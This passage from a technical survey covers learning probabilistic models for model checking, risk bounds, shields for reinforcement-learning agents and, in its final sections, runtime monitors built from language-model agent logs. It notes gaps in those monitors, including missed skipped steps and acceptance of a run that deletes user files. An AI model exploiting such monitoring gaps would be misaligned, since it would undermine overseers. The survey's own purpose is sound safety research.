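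The formula gives all uncertainty the same weight, including uncertainty about behaviour unrelated to a hazard. It also treats the tree's nodes as separate states, so if two nodes represent the same state, some tests collect information that merging the nodes would have provided without those tests.

### Steering towards the target event

In 2019, Bernhard Aichernig and Martin Tappler published a method that directs IoAlergia's sampling towards one event. They call it probabilistic black-box reachability checking. It starts with a batch of random traces and then repeats three steps:

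1. IoAlergia learns a model from all the traces collected so far.
2. PRISM calculates the scheduler that makes the event most likely within the step limit.
3. The tester collects another batch, choosing some inputs with this scheduler and the rest at random.

In most experiments, 75% of the inputs were random at first, and this share fell by a twentieth each round. When the environment returned an output impossible in the model, the tester chose the remaining inputs of that trial at random. After the last round, the tester ran the final scheduler without deliberate random choices. Estimating its success rate to within 0.01 with 99% confidence takes ln(2/0.01)/(2 · 0.01²), or about 26,500 runs.

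All the systems were simulations that the learner treated as black boxes. One was a TCP server with added random crashes. Random testing caused a crash within 16 steps in fewer than 1% of runs, while the best possible strategy does so in 77%. The method usually came close to this optimum. IoAlergia produced good strategies much less reliably from the same number of traces, all collected at random.

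Running the strategy on the real system can also expose errors in the probabilities computed from the model. For MQTT, one learned model gave a Pmax of 0.724 for a crash within ten steps, but the true value is 0.651. No strategy can produce a crash rate above the true value in the long run, so a sufficiently large test would have revealed the overestimate.

Repeated learning and model checking took about 12 minutes for TCP, compared with 25 seconds for learning once from random traces. But if each step of the real server took 10 milliseconds, both approaches would also need 4.7 hours of testing.

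### How greedy sampling gets stuck

The tester mostly repeats the best strategy found so far, so an early strategy that works only moderately well can keep it from finding a better one. In the learned model, an untried input leads to a "don't know" state that works like the chaos state in L\*MDP. The scheduler avoids these inputs as a result, so only the tester's random choices can try them.

Suppose a better route to the target begins with five particular inputs that the current strategy never uses. With four inputs to choose from and 75% random choices, about one trace in 4,300 begins with those five. By round 50, only 6% of choices are random, and one trace in 1.3 billion does. Sparse data away from the current strategy's usual route also cause IoAlergia to merge states that it should keep separate, which can hide the better route even after a trace has followed it.

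Aichernig and Tappler argue that the models still converge if the share of random inputs never reaches zero, but their schedule reduces that share too quickly to ensure convergence. The share starts at 0.75 and falls by 5% after each round of 1,000 traces, so even infinitely many rounds would contain only about 1,000 · 0.75 / (1 − 0.95) = 15,000 random choices of the first input. Inputs that the strategy avoids would therefore get a limited number of trials, while the convergence theorem requires that number to keep growing.

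Their stopping rule cannot detect the problem either. It ends the search when successive strategies choose almost the same inputs for six rounds, which also happens when the sampling is stuck.

### Testing each strategy of an active learner

In 2023, Junya Shijubo, Masaki Waga and Kohei Suenaga combined the loop with L\*MDP. *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* presents their method, ProbBBC, which works as follows:

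1. L\*MDP builds a hypothesis from its observation table.
2. PRISM calculates Pmax and the scheduler that achieves it.
3. The tester runs this scheduler 5,000 times and uses Student's t-test to compare the success rate with Pmax.
4. If the two differ, the program searches the stored traces, shortest first, for one after which the observed outputs don't match the model. L\*MDP uses this trace as a counterexample.
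5. If the program finds no disagreement, the tester looks for differences elsewhere with uniformly random inputs. These tests get longer when they find nothing.

The traces from step 3 also go into L\*MDP's table. If a trace contains an output that was impossible in the hypothesis, or if the table is no longer closed and consistent, learning resumes immediately. Shijubo and colleagues proved that steps 1 to 4 cannot repeat forever, so the random tests in step 5 are always run eventually and the convergence theorem for L\*MDP still holds.

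For a success rate near 0.5, the standard error over 5,000 runs is 0.007, so the t-test will usually miss an error of less than about 0.015.

The table compares ProbBBC with the 2019 method after equal numbers of steps on each system. Each figure is how often the best strategy found caused the event, averaged over 20 repetitions. The last column is for ProbBBC without steps 3 and 4.

| System | Event | True Pmax | ProbBBC | 2019 method | ProbBBC, no strategy test |
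|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gridworld | F≤9 goal | 0.618 | 0.617 | 0.569 | 0.616 |
| Second gridworld | F≤12 goal | 0.671 | 0.672 | 0.068 | 0.100 |
| Slot machine | F≤16 top prize | 0.510 | 0.507 | 0.480 | 0.030 |
| Slot machine, limited outputs | F≤16 top prize | 0.510 | 0.509 | 0.448 | 0.484 |
| MQTT | F≤16 crash | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.815 | 0.805 |
| TCP | F≤16 crash | 0.771 | 0.768 | 0.771 | 0.019 |
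| Consensus protocol | F≤19 finished | 0.250 | 0.251 | 0.218 | 0.113 |

ProbBBC came close to the optimum on every system. The largest gap between the methods was on the second gridworld, where ProbBBC's worst repetition reached the goal 65.6% of the time, while the 2019 method sometimes found no working strategy. This comparison may be somewhat unfair, because Shijubo and colleagues used the settings from 2019. Aichernig and Tappler had tested only the smaller gridworld then, and they had warned that performance drops as the grid gets wider.

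The 2019 method was just as good on MQTT and TCP. Greedy sampling works well when the first traces to reach the event already follow a good route, because further tests then refine that route.

The version with limited outputs is the same slot machine, but its display shows only which reels have a bar, so it has 12 different outputs instead of 31. The 2019 method did worse on this version, perhaps partly because it had 7 million steps instead of 15 million. ProbBBC did slightly better despite also having fewer steps. Hiding details can make learning easier if they don't affect the machine's later behaviour. Some of the details hidden here don't, so L\*MDP could combine more states, and its models averaged about 50 states instead of 160.

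Shijubo and colleagues attribute ProbBBC's advantage mainly to L\*MDP's broader coverage, but the last column suggests that coverage alone is not enough. Without the strategy test, the success rate on TCP fell from 0.768 to 0.019, and on the second gridworld it was almost as low as the 2019 method's. L\*MDP would eventually have learned these systems without that test, but uniformly random tests rarely reach the states that matter for the event.

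L\*MDP tries inputs throughout the environment, including parts unrelated to the event, so its strategies improved more slowly at first on several systems. Computing time also grows quickly with the number of states. On random 196-state gridworlds with the until property (not hole) U goal, ProbBBC took about 3.5 hours to get within 2.5% of the true Pmax. The time grew roughly with the number of states to the power 3.38, so doubling the states multiplied it by about ten. If this trend continued, 1,000 states would take about a month. Much of the time goes into making the observation table closed and consistent.

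### Why a tested strategy gives only a lower bound

Suppose the event is harmful and a fixed strategy causes it in a fraction p̂ of n independent runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, with confidence 1 − δ,

Pmax ≥ (true probability under this strategy) ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

If harm occurs in 20% of 5,000 runs, Pmax is at least 0.18 with 95% confidence. This holds even if the learned model is completely wrong, because the model and scheduler together are a rule for choosing inputs based on the history, and Pmax is at least as high as the probability of harm under any such rule. The test can therefore show that an environment violates a requirement such as "no agent can cause harm with probability above 0.1".

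The tester must use new runs and fix their number in advance. Choosing the highest of several noisy risk estimates, or stopping as soon as the result looks bad enough, overstates the risk. According to *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, a tester who keeps adding runs and recalculating an ordinary confidence interval will almost surely get an interval that excludes the true value at some point.

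The rate of harm in test runs can be low even when Pmax is high. In the earlier example of a false merge, harm follows with probability 0.9 after input a and 0.1 after input b, but L\*MDP's model can give 0.1 for both. If the scheduler happens to choose b, harm occurs in about 10% of the test runs, as predicted, and the strategy passes the test even though the true Pmax is 0.9.

*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) also notes that sampling schedulers and testing them gives a lower bound on Pmax, and that how close the bound comes depends heavily on the environment. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) adds that a randomly sampled strategy is likely to be near the optimum only if good strategies are common. They are rare when an accident requires one particular sequence of ten inputs, with four to choose from each time. There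 are over a million possible sequences, and if the outputs give no hint of progress, a tester has to try them almost blindly.

The loop also can't target an event whose label has never appeared in the traces. Pmax is then 0 in the model and all schedulers are equally good, so only random tests or general exploration can find the first example. Disagreement in the consensus protocol was such an event, and both learners missed it. The experiments here used the same protocol, but their goal was to finish it, so they don't show whether ProbBBC would have found a disagreement. The added crashes in MQTT and TCP were also fairly common, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.05 at the affected responses.

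An upper bound on Pmax has to cover every strategy, including untried ones. For events without a step limit, this requires knowing which transitions are possible, or at least a minimum probability for every transition that can occur. Otherwise, a transition too rare to appear in the data could still make harm certain in the long run. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) used such a minimum to calculate guarantees that were often reasonably precise within minutes.

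## Comparisons with methods that do not learn the states

If a developer only wants to know the probability that a particular agent causes an accident within 11 steps, they can run the agent many times for 11 steps and calculate the fraction of runs with an accident. This is the simplest form of statistical model checking. It works whether the environment has thirty states or infinitely many, even if some are hidden. It needs only independent runs that start under the same conditions.

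Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs. To estimate a probability to within t with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to have

n = ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

The formula gives 18,445 runs for an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, and 738 for an error of at most 0.05, regardless of the number of states. On the first gridworld, 18,445 runs of 11 steps would take about 203,000 steps, whereas L\*MDP used about 3.1 million and gave no error bound for its model. L\*SMM, which is more sample-efficient, still used 44,954 traces.

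The formula overestimates the number of runs needed when the event is unlikely. If the true probability is 0.02, the usual normal approximation gives about 750 runs for an error of 0.01.

The developer can also use the same runs to answer many questions. For 95% confidence that 100 estimates are all within 0.01 of the truth, δ becomes 0.05/100 and n rises only to 41,470. The developer has to choose the 100 questions before looking at the results. After that, new runs are necessary only if the old ones stopped too early, the log lacks a label or the agent has changed.

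### Equal time

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, asked whether learning a model gives better answers than direct estimation in the same amount of time. They used Markov chains, so there were no inputs to choose. Most of the chains came from PRISM's benchmark suite, including models of protocols for leader election, contract signing and anonymous communication, and the rest were randomly generated.

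Wang and colleagues tested two learners, the state-merging algorithm that Mao and colleagues published in 2011 and a new genetic algorithm. They developed the genetic algorithm after finding that BIC can rise and fall repeatedly as the state-merging algorithm's parameter ε changes, so a golden section search can miss the best ε. The genetic algorithm starts from the same prefix tree but has no compatibility test. It randomly assigns each node to a state, never putting nodes with different labels in the same state, and scores the resulting model with BIC. It keeps the best assignments, then combines and randomly alters them to produce the next generation. It begins with one state per label and adds states until the best score stops improving.

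With time budgets from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, statistical model checking was significantly more accurate than learning a model by state merging or with a genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm usually did better than state merging. Both learners were accurate on small systems, such as random chains with eight states, but could be far off on larger ones. In some cases their estimates fluctuated as the data grew, so a developer would not know which estimate to trust.

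Individual systems caused different problems. In the leader election protocol, the true probability of electing a leader jumps as the number of rounds allowed rises. The learned models smoothed out the jumps and were badly wrong for three, four and five rounds, while direct estimates followed them. For the contract signing protocol, the traces contained dozens of integer variables, and the learners would have needed days. They finished in seconds once Wang and colleagues had simplified the traces, but choosing a suitable simplification is difficult in general. In a data transfer protocol, the events of interest were too rare to be likely to appear in the data, so the learned models gave them probability 0, and direct estimation fails there for the same reason.

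The study's design favours direct estimation in two ways. First, the simulator produced runs almost instantly, so statistical model checking could use all its time to generate new runs, while the learners also had to build models. If each run had taken a second, both sides would have had roughly the same number of runs. Second, a Markov chain has no Pmax to find, and finding Pmax is one of the main reasons to learn a model.

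Wang and colleagues also studied two kinds of system that nobody could restart often enough for direct estimation. For these, they learned models from one long recording, using the last few observations as the state. On simulated gene networks with 1,024 states, 20,000 observations gave a mean squared error of 0.47 · 10⁻⁷ in the long-run probabilities of the states. The typical error per state was therefore about 0.0002, or about a fifth of the average state's probability of about 0.001, although Wang and colleagues call these models reasonably precise.

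The other system was a real water treatment plant. The learned models predicted the readings of three of its roughly 50 sensors, and on data from another day they gave the actual next reading an average probability of at least 0.97. The readings change slowly, so a model that predicts no change would probably also score well.

### Equal data

In their 2016 experiments, Mao and colleagues applied IoAlergia and direct estimation to the same traces. For direct estimation, they took IoAlergia's prefix tree before any merging, divided the counts by their totals and used PRISM to check the tree as an MDP. They tested both methods on the 61 properties of the slot machines with hidden spin counts. The table gives the number of properties for which each method wrongly gave an event a probability of 0 or 1.

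| Symbols of data | Three rounds, tree | Three rounds, IoAlergia | Five rounds, tree | Five rounds, IoAlergia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 12 | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| 40,000 | 9 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| 80,000 | 7 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 320,000 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The tree did worst on events with true probabilities between 0.002 and 0.03. It often gave these events probability zero because it contains only recorded runs. Merging lets a model combine the beginning of one trace with the end of another, so the model can give a positive probability to an accident that no single trace contains, but also to one that never happens.

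Neither method was clearly more accurate overall. With a million symbols on the three-round machine, the tree's average Kullback–Leibler error was 0.012, excluding two properties with infinite errors. IoAlergia's was 0.0048 at ε = 0.5 and 0.013 at ε = 0.01.

Calculating Pmax on the tree also introduces an upward bias that estimating a fixed agent's risk does not, because the backward recursion takes the maximum over inputs at every node. Suppose that four inputs each succeed with probability 0.5 and that each has been tried ten times at some node. The highest of the four observed frequencies averages 0.66. A merged model has the same kind of bias, but the bias is smaller because each state has more data.

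All the slot machine traces ran to the end of the game, which is ideal for direct estimation. On the workstation cluster, recordings averaged 50 observations and the network kept running afterwards. The learned models were clearly better there:

| Recordings (four workstations per group) | Mean error, tree | Mean error, learned model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.061 | 0.039 |
| 107 | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| 402 | 0.037 | 0.015 |

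The tree's estimates became less accurate as the time limit grew, probably because fewer recordings reached that far.

Checking all 61 slot machine properties took several hours on the largest trees and a few seconds on the learned models. Mao and colleagues do not consider this a fair comparison, because PRISM handles large unstructured trees badly. But merging the nodes took only about as long as building the tree, so learning takes roughly as long as one round of direct estimation, and further properties can then be checked quickly.

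The two studies reach different conclusions mainly because they treat data differently. Direct estimation is hard to improve on when the agent is fixed and new runs are easy to generate, but state merging can extract more information from the data when only a fixed log is available.

### One agent or every agent

A direct estimate applies only to the agent that produced the runs. If its developer retrains it, the old runs help very little. When the inputs in a log were chosen at random from four options, only about one 11-step run in 4.2 million matches the choices of another agent that follows a fixed rule. A learned model is estimated from individual steps, so every recorded use of an input in a state improves the predictions for all agents. The model also gives an estimate of Pmax without further runs, whereas trying out schedulers, as ProbBBC does, gives only a lower bound.

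Direct estimation also has trouble with events that have no step limit, because a run that has avoided an accident for 1,000 steps may still have one later. A model checker can calculate the probability of such an event over unlimited runs of a learned model, but a mistake in the model, such as the false repair in the coffee model, can make the answer completely wrong.

### When the learner can see the state

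The learner can observe the state of some environments directly. A simulator may give access to its internal variables, and the 2012 slot machine displayed all the relevant parts of its state. The learner then doesn't need to infer states, and can estimate the probabilities by counting how often each outcome follows each input in each state. It can also calculate how far each estimate might be from the true probability.

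An interval MDP uses these ranges instead of a single number for each transition. If 79 of 100 button presses at beep gave coffee, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability p of coffee between 0.654 and 0.926 with 95% confidence. For the original coffee machine, with its other transitions known, Pmax(F≤4 coffee) is 1 − (1 − p)², so it lies between 0.880 and 0.995. The true value is 0.96. If 8,000 of 10,000 presses gave coffee, the range for Pmax would shrink to between 0.954 and 0.965.

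Larger models need the backward recursion, with one extra step. For an upper bound on risk, the calculation first gives every next state its lowest allowed probability. It then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous next states, up to their upper limits. For example, suppose an input has three possible results:

| Next state | Allowed probability | Risk from there | Probability in the worst case |
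|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 0.01 to 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Detour | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Safety | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0 | 0.60 |

The upper bound is 0.05 + 0.35 · 0.3 = 0.155. Filling up the safest states first gives the lower bound, 0.01 + 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.07.

An error bound that covers every agent requires a lot of data. The first gridworld has 140 combinations of state and input. Suppose a developer can see the state and wants Pmax(F≤11 goal) to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. The k-step bound allows an error of at most 0.0047 in each distribution. If each combination has two possible next states, the developer needs about 200,000 observations of every combination, or 28 million steps in total. Estimating the probability for one agent to the same accuracy takes 738 runs, or about 8,100 steps.

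The 28 million steps are a worst case, and intervals calculated from real counts often give a useful answer with fewer steps. L\*MDP came within 0.003 of the true value with 3.1 million steps, without seeing the state. But a developer who did not know the true value could not have told how accurate the model was.

The choice of statistical method also affects the error bounds. *What Are the Odds?* calls the methods used until then in model-based statistical model checking "quite naive". For example, if an input caused a failure in 10 of 1,000 uses, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 0.053 on its failure probability. The exact binomial interval, which accounts for the lower variance of rare events, gives 0.018. Over 20 steps that each use this input, the corresponding limits on the probability of at least one failure are 0.66 and 0.31.

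Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, compared Hoeffding intervals with a Bayesian alternative. Both methods assume that the learner knows which transitions are possible. The Bayesian method starts with a wide range and treats it as if it came from n earlier observations. If an outcome then occurs k times in N uses, each end of the range moves to

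(n · old end + k) / (n + N).

The method uses a larger n when the new frequencies lie within the old ranges and a smaller n when they lie outside, so the range moves faster in the second case. With the settings in the paper, 79 coffees in 100 presses give a range of 0.718 to 0.809, which is a third as wide as Hoeffding's but has no comparable guarantee. If the true probability were 0.83, 79 coffees would be an ordinary result, but the range would exclude that value.

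In all the environments tested, the Bayesian method found an optimal policy first. Models with a single estimate for each probability often predicted better performance than their policies achieved, while models with intervals generally gave conservative predictions. In another experiment, Suilen and colleagues swapped the environment's probabilities partway through learning. Only the Bayesian method, with a limit on n so that old data could not dominate, found the best policy both before and after the change.

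### Bounds without a step limit

For unbounded reachability, Ashok and colleagues use a known minimum transition probability to rule out transitions that the learner has never seen. If the minimum is 0.01, the 3/n rule requires about 300 uses of an input in a state. For 95% confidence across 140 combinations of state and input, each combination needs 790 uses.

The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability of reaching a target from each state. It uses a cautious lower estimate of each observed transition's probability, which leaves some probability unassigned. The upper bound assumes that all of this remainder leads to the target, and the lower bound assumes that none of it does. In the paper's example, an input leads to the target or to a dead end with probability 0.5 each. After five uses, one of which reached the target, the algorithm is 90% confident that the dead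 end has a probability of at least 0.32, so the upper bound falls to 0.68. After 500 uses, the bounds are about 0.45 and 0.55. An earlier algorithm would have needed more than a billion steps before its first update.

If an agent can loop among several states forever, each state's upper bound can stay at 1 because the others' bounds are also 1. Once the algorithm has enough data to rule out an undiscovered exit, it lowers their bounds to the upper bound of the best known exit, or to 0 if there is none.

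Ashok and colleagues ran the algorithm for up to 30 minutes on 16 benchmark tasks, 11 of them MDPs. They compared learners given only the minimum probability with learners also given the number of next states each input could lead to.

| | Minimum probability only | Number of next states also known |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a range narrower than 0.1 | 6 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Range on the 272-state consensus protocol | 0.171 | 0.009 |
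| Range on a wireless network protocol | 0.867 | 0 |

Knowing which transitions exist is therefore very useful, even without their probabilities. IoAlergia and L\*MDP have to infer both the states and the transitions from data.

*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves that samples alone are not enough, in general, to certify that an event has probability 1, but that knowing a minimum transition probability makes a certificate possible. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) uses the same kind of sample count as Ashok and colleagues to limit the chance of missing a transition.

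*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) uses different prior knowledge, the expected conditional distance L, which is the average number of steps to the target in runs that reach it. Cutting every run off after 2(L + 1)/ε steps changes the probability of reaching the target by at most ε/2, so one can then use a method for bounded events. In the earlier example with two exits of probability 0.001 each, L is 500. For ε = 0.02, the formula gives about 50,000 steps, although about 2,000 would be enough.

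Visible states also help when the environment cannot be reset. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains*, calculated how much data it takes to learn a Markov chain from one long sequence of states. The amount depends on how quickly the effect of the starting state fades and how often the chain visits its rarest state. A learner can estimate both from the same sequence. Their result does not cover systems that take inputs.

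### Adding intervals to a learned model

A developer who cannot see the states might use IoAlergia or L\*MDP to learn them and then replace each estimated probability with an interval. The resulting bounds would hold only if the learned states and transitions were right. In the coffee log, all 100 button presses on jammed machines led to a beep, so Hoeffding's inequality gives that transition a probability between 0.86 and 1. But in IoAlergia's model the transition leads to the beep state of a working machine, and putting an interval around its probability does not correct the wrong target state.

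The intervals would also need fresh runs, because pooled counts are not independent samples. The developer could use those runs to compare the model's predictions with direct estimates for a few agents, which takes 738 runs per agent for an accuracy of 0.05. An agent that behaves differently from those few could still reach a part of the model that is wrong.

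## Uses with reinforcement-learning and language-model agents

A learned model can also help an agent while it is still training. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards, and its practice runs are the kind of traces that IoAlergia takes as input. In 2022, researchers at Graz University of Technology used such traces to give agents a memory and block risky actions. Since 2025, other groups have built models from the logs of language-model agents.

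### Learned states as memory

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, keeps a table with a value for every combination of state and action. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and reaches state s′, it updates the table:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max over actions a′ of Q(s′, a′)).

Here α is the learning rate, and γ discounts later rewards. The method works if the agent can observe the state. If it observes only which room it is in, all positions in that room share one row of the table, although they may require different actions.

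Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2022) used IoAlergia to split Q-table rows that share an observation, in *Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability Guided by Learned Environment Models*. At regular intervals, IoAlergia learns an MDP from all the traces so far, ignoring the rewards. The program runs this MDP alongside the environment and adds its current state to what the agent observes, so "Room 1, state 0" and "Room 1, state 3" get separate rows. If a trace takes a step that the MDP doesn't contain, the program keeps the last known state and sets a flag. Each time a new MDP is learned, the program empties the Q-table and refills it by replaying all the stored episodes.

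The hidden part of an environment can require infinitely many such states. In one of the paper's examples, a drinks machine has a hidden setting. The first coin sets it to tea with probability 0.2 and to coffee otherwise, and the machine beeps in both cases. Each further coin switches a tea setting to coffee with probability 0.8 and leaves a coffee setting unchanged. Pressing the button gives tea with probability 0.2 after one coin, 0.04 after two and 0.008 after three, so each number of coins needs its own state. At ε = 0.05, the Hoeffding test separates the first two states after about 290 observations of each, the second and third after 7,200, and the third and fourth after 180,000. Muškardin and colleagues expect IoAlergia to stop at about three states, which is accurate enough for most purposes because the remaining differences are below 0.01. If a finite number of states is enough and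 the agent keeps trying every action, the method converges to an optimal policy.

They tested it on four small mazes against six neural-network methods. Three of these received the last five observations as input, and three used a recurrent network with its own memory. Each method had up to 30,000 training episodes. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal, with the training episodes in brackets.

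| Task | Optimal | Q-learning with learned states | Best neural method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office World | 12 | 12 (3,000) | 12 (1,000) |
| Confusing Office World | 12 | 18 (16,000) | no working policy |
| Gravity Domain | 18 | 18 (2,000) | 75 (30,000) |
| Thin Maze | 20 | 32 (27,000) | no working policy |

In the Confusing Office World, rooms in opposite corners look the same but require opposite moves. In the Gravity Domain, gravity pulls the agent down half the time until it reaches a switch. The neural methods never learned to use the switch and reached the goal in only half of the test episodes. In the Thin Maze, the agent observes only the goal and the walls it bumps into.

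These results are from the best training run of each method, so typical runs may be worse. They also measure how useful the states are, not how accurate the probabilities are, and a model with poor probabilities can still split the table's rows in the right places. Muškardin and colleagues did not use their models to check any safety property.

### Shields computed from an agent's own traces

A shield is a program that removes risky actions from an agent's options before the agent chooses. Computing a shield normally requires a model of the environment. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) learned this model from the agent's own training runs.

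Let safe(s, a, k) be the highest probability of avoiding a violation for k steps when the agent starts with action a in state s. The backward recursion for bounded properties gives this number for every state and action. The shield blocks a if

safe(s, a, k) < λ · max over actions b of safe(s, b, k).

Tappler and colleagues used k = 2 and λ = 0.95. The rule judges each action relative to the safest one available, so at least one action always remains. If the safest action in a state has a 0.6 chance of avoiding a violation, the shield allows every action with a chance of at least 0.57. The shield also does not limit the risk over a whole episode. An agent that took a permitted 5% risk at each of 20 steps would have a 0.64 probability of a violation.

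In the experiments, a Q-learning agent had to cross slippery gridworlds without falling into pits. The agent saw its coordinates, but IoAlergia received only the terrain under the agent and the directions of any neighbouring pits. After every 1,000 episodes, IoAlergia learned a new model from all the traces so far, and the tool Tempest computed a new shield. The first shield allowed every action because the agent had to fall into some pits before the model could contain them. During training, the model treated an untried action as leaving the agent where it was, which encouraged exploration. For a shield used after training, Tappler and colleagues recommend treating untried actions as violations.

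They used 24 gridworlds, with three layouts in eight sizes, and repeated each experiment 30 times for 30,000 episodes:

- In the zigzag layout, the direct route crosses slippery tiles next to pits. The shield made almost no difference on the three smallest grids. On the fourth, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents needed about twice as many. On the two largest, unshielded agents still did not reach the goal consistently at the end of training.
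- In the largest grid with walls, all 30 shielded agents reached the goal consistently after about 18,000 episodes. Unshielded agents did not manage this in 30,000.
- In the third layout, the pits were farther from the best routes, and the shield had almost no effect at any size.

Agents began to fall into pits less often at about the same time as their rewards rose. In the grids with walls, the shield helped when the learned model had fewer states than the grid had tiles. On the three smallest grids, the model had slightly more states than tiles, partly because leaving out the coordinates creates hidden state, which a deterministic model needs extra states to represent.

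The short horizon makes the shield tolerant of small errors. By the k-step bound, an error of 0.01 per step changes a two-step probability by at most 0.02. Larger errors in the model's structure can still matter. On the largest zigzag grid, the number of falls varied widely between repetitions until the end of training, and Tappler and colleagues suggest that some models lacked safety-relevant information.

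A shield also affects the data used to learn the next model, because the agent picks only from the allowed actions even when it explores at random. If a safe action happens to fail in two of its first ten trials, the shield may block it, and the agent then collects no further evidence in that state to correct the estimate. IoAlergia's convergence theorem does not cover this case, because it requires the agent to keep trying every input.

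### Turning continuous readings into labels

A robot's sensors return real numbers that almost never repeat exactly, so a prefix tree built from raw readings would have a separate branch for nearly every trace. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem. Its method reduces the number of dimensions in the readings, clusters similar readings, and gives IoAlergia the cluster as the output. It then uses a policy computed from the learned model to collect more traces, and learns again. On four standard control tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft and balancing a pole on a cart, policies computed from the learned models solved the task.

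A model can be good enough for an agent to succeed at a task and still give inaccurate risk estimates. Suppose a lander breaks if it touches down faster than 2 metres per second, and one cluster covers speeds from 1.5 to 2.5. The model then gives safe and fatal landings the same label, so a model checker cannot tell them apart. The developer can avoid this by giving crashes their own label before clustering. Even then, the chance of a crash on the next step may depend on the exact speed within a cluster, and the model averages these chances, as it does for the slot machine's two identical bars. Smaller clusters reduce this problem but leave less data for each.

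### Reducing an agent's log to a few dozen labels

Messages in a language-model agent's log rarely repeat word for word either. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) replaced each message with a short activity label. If the message calls a tool, the label is the tool's name. Otherwise it is an action tag, a type of command or, failing that, the sender and the kind of content. Their twelve public datasets cover coding, web, desktop and customer-service agents. Each dataset contains 184 to 8,337 runs and yields 6 to 42 labels.

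The learning step is much simpler than IoAlergia. It builds a prefix tree and merges all nodes that follow the same activity, without a statistical test. Each automaton therefore has one state per activity plus an initial state. The automata had 7 to 43 states, and learning took less than a second. They could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs.

The drawback is that the model contains no history beyond the last activity. On the coffee log, the method would combine all 221 button presses, 95 of which produced coffee, and estimate the chance of coffee at 0.43. The true value is 0.8 on a working machine and 0 on a jammed one. When Cho and colleagues ran Alergia on their agent data, it produced up to six times as many states as their method, with 149 instead of 25 for the web agent in WebArena. They see the extra states as a disadvantage because each has less data. But some of those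 states could represent real differences in what happens next, which would matter for a safety check.

Cho and colleagues used the automata mainly to predict whether a run would fail. They calculated how often each run visited each state, how many errors occurred there and how surprising the transitions were, then trained a classifier on these features. They measured its performance by the probability that it gives a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one. Random guessing would give 0.5. This probability ranged from 0.70 on a synthetic coding dataset to 0.94 for telecom customer service, and was 0.89 on ATBench, the only dataset with safety labels.

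The automaton accounts for only part of this performance. For the coding agent SWE-agent, the automaton-based approach scored 0.80, compared with 0.72 for simple statistics of the whole run. When both approaches used the same type of classifier and the alternative had richer features, the gap narrowed to 0.81 versus 0.79. A monitor that stopped SWE-agent runs early had an F1 score of 0.904, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures caught. Flagging every run would have scored higher, at 0.914, because 84% of the runs failed.

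The method deletes any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of a state, so the model can lose a dangerous action that was seen once. The automata also detect missing steps poorly. When Cho and colleagues removed a single step from telecom runs, the automaton still accepted 39% of the altered runs, so it might not flag an agent that skipped a required confirmation.

In a much smaller study, *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026) used screenshots from only three successful runs of an agent using a code editor. Their program built a prefix tree for each run and merged screens that looked alike, using a language model to decide unclear cases. It then found the screens that every successful path had to pass through, and accepted a new run if these appeared in the right order. It judged all 25 test runs correctly, including 14 failures,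 while the agent's own reports of success or failure were right 82% of the time.

All the tests came from one artificial task and included 14 failures, so the true miss rate could be as high as 19% at the 95% confidence level. Three examples are also too few to separate required steps from common ones. A loading screen that appears in half of all runs has a one-in-eight chance of appearing in all three examples, and the program would then reject later runs without it. Because the check allows any extra steps between the required screens, it would also accept a run that deleted the user's files. The model contains no probabilities, so it can't be used to estimate risk.

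### Calculating the risk while an agent runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first released as *Pro2Guard* (2025), applies probabilistic model checking to a model learned from agent logs. It calculates how likely the agent is to remain safe and intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold.

An expert first writes a list of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, so n conditions give at most 2ⁿ states. Since the states are known in advance, the system needs no state merging and only counts transitions. The result is a Markov chain that describes the agent and its environment together. The probability of moving from state i to state j is

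(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ),

where nᵢⱼ is the number of observed moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of all moves from i, and kᵢ is the number of moves that the expert considers possible.

This formula gives a hazard a positive probability even if it has never been observed, whereas IoAlergia and L\*MDP would give it a probability of 0. After 96 observations of a state with four possible moves, an unseen move gets a probability of 0.01. That is safer than 0, but it comes from the formula and not from evidence about the hazard, so an accident that happens once in a million steps would get the same estimate.

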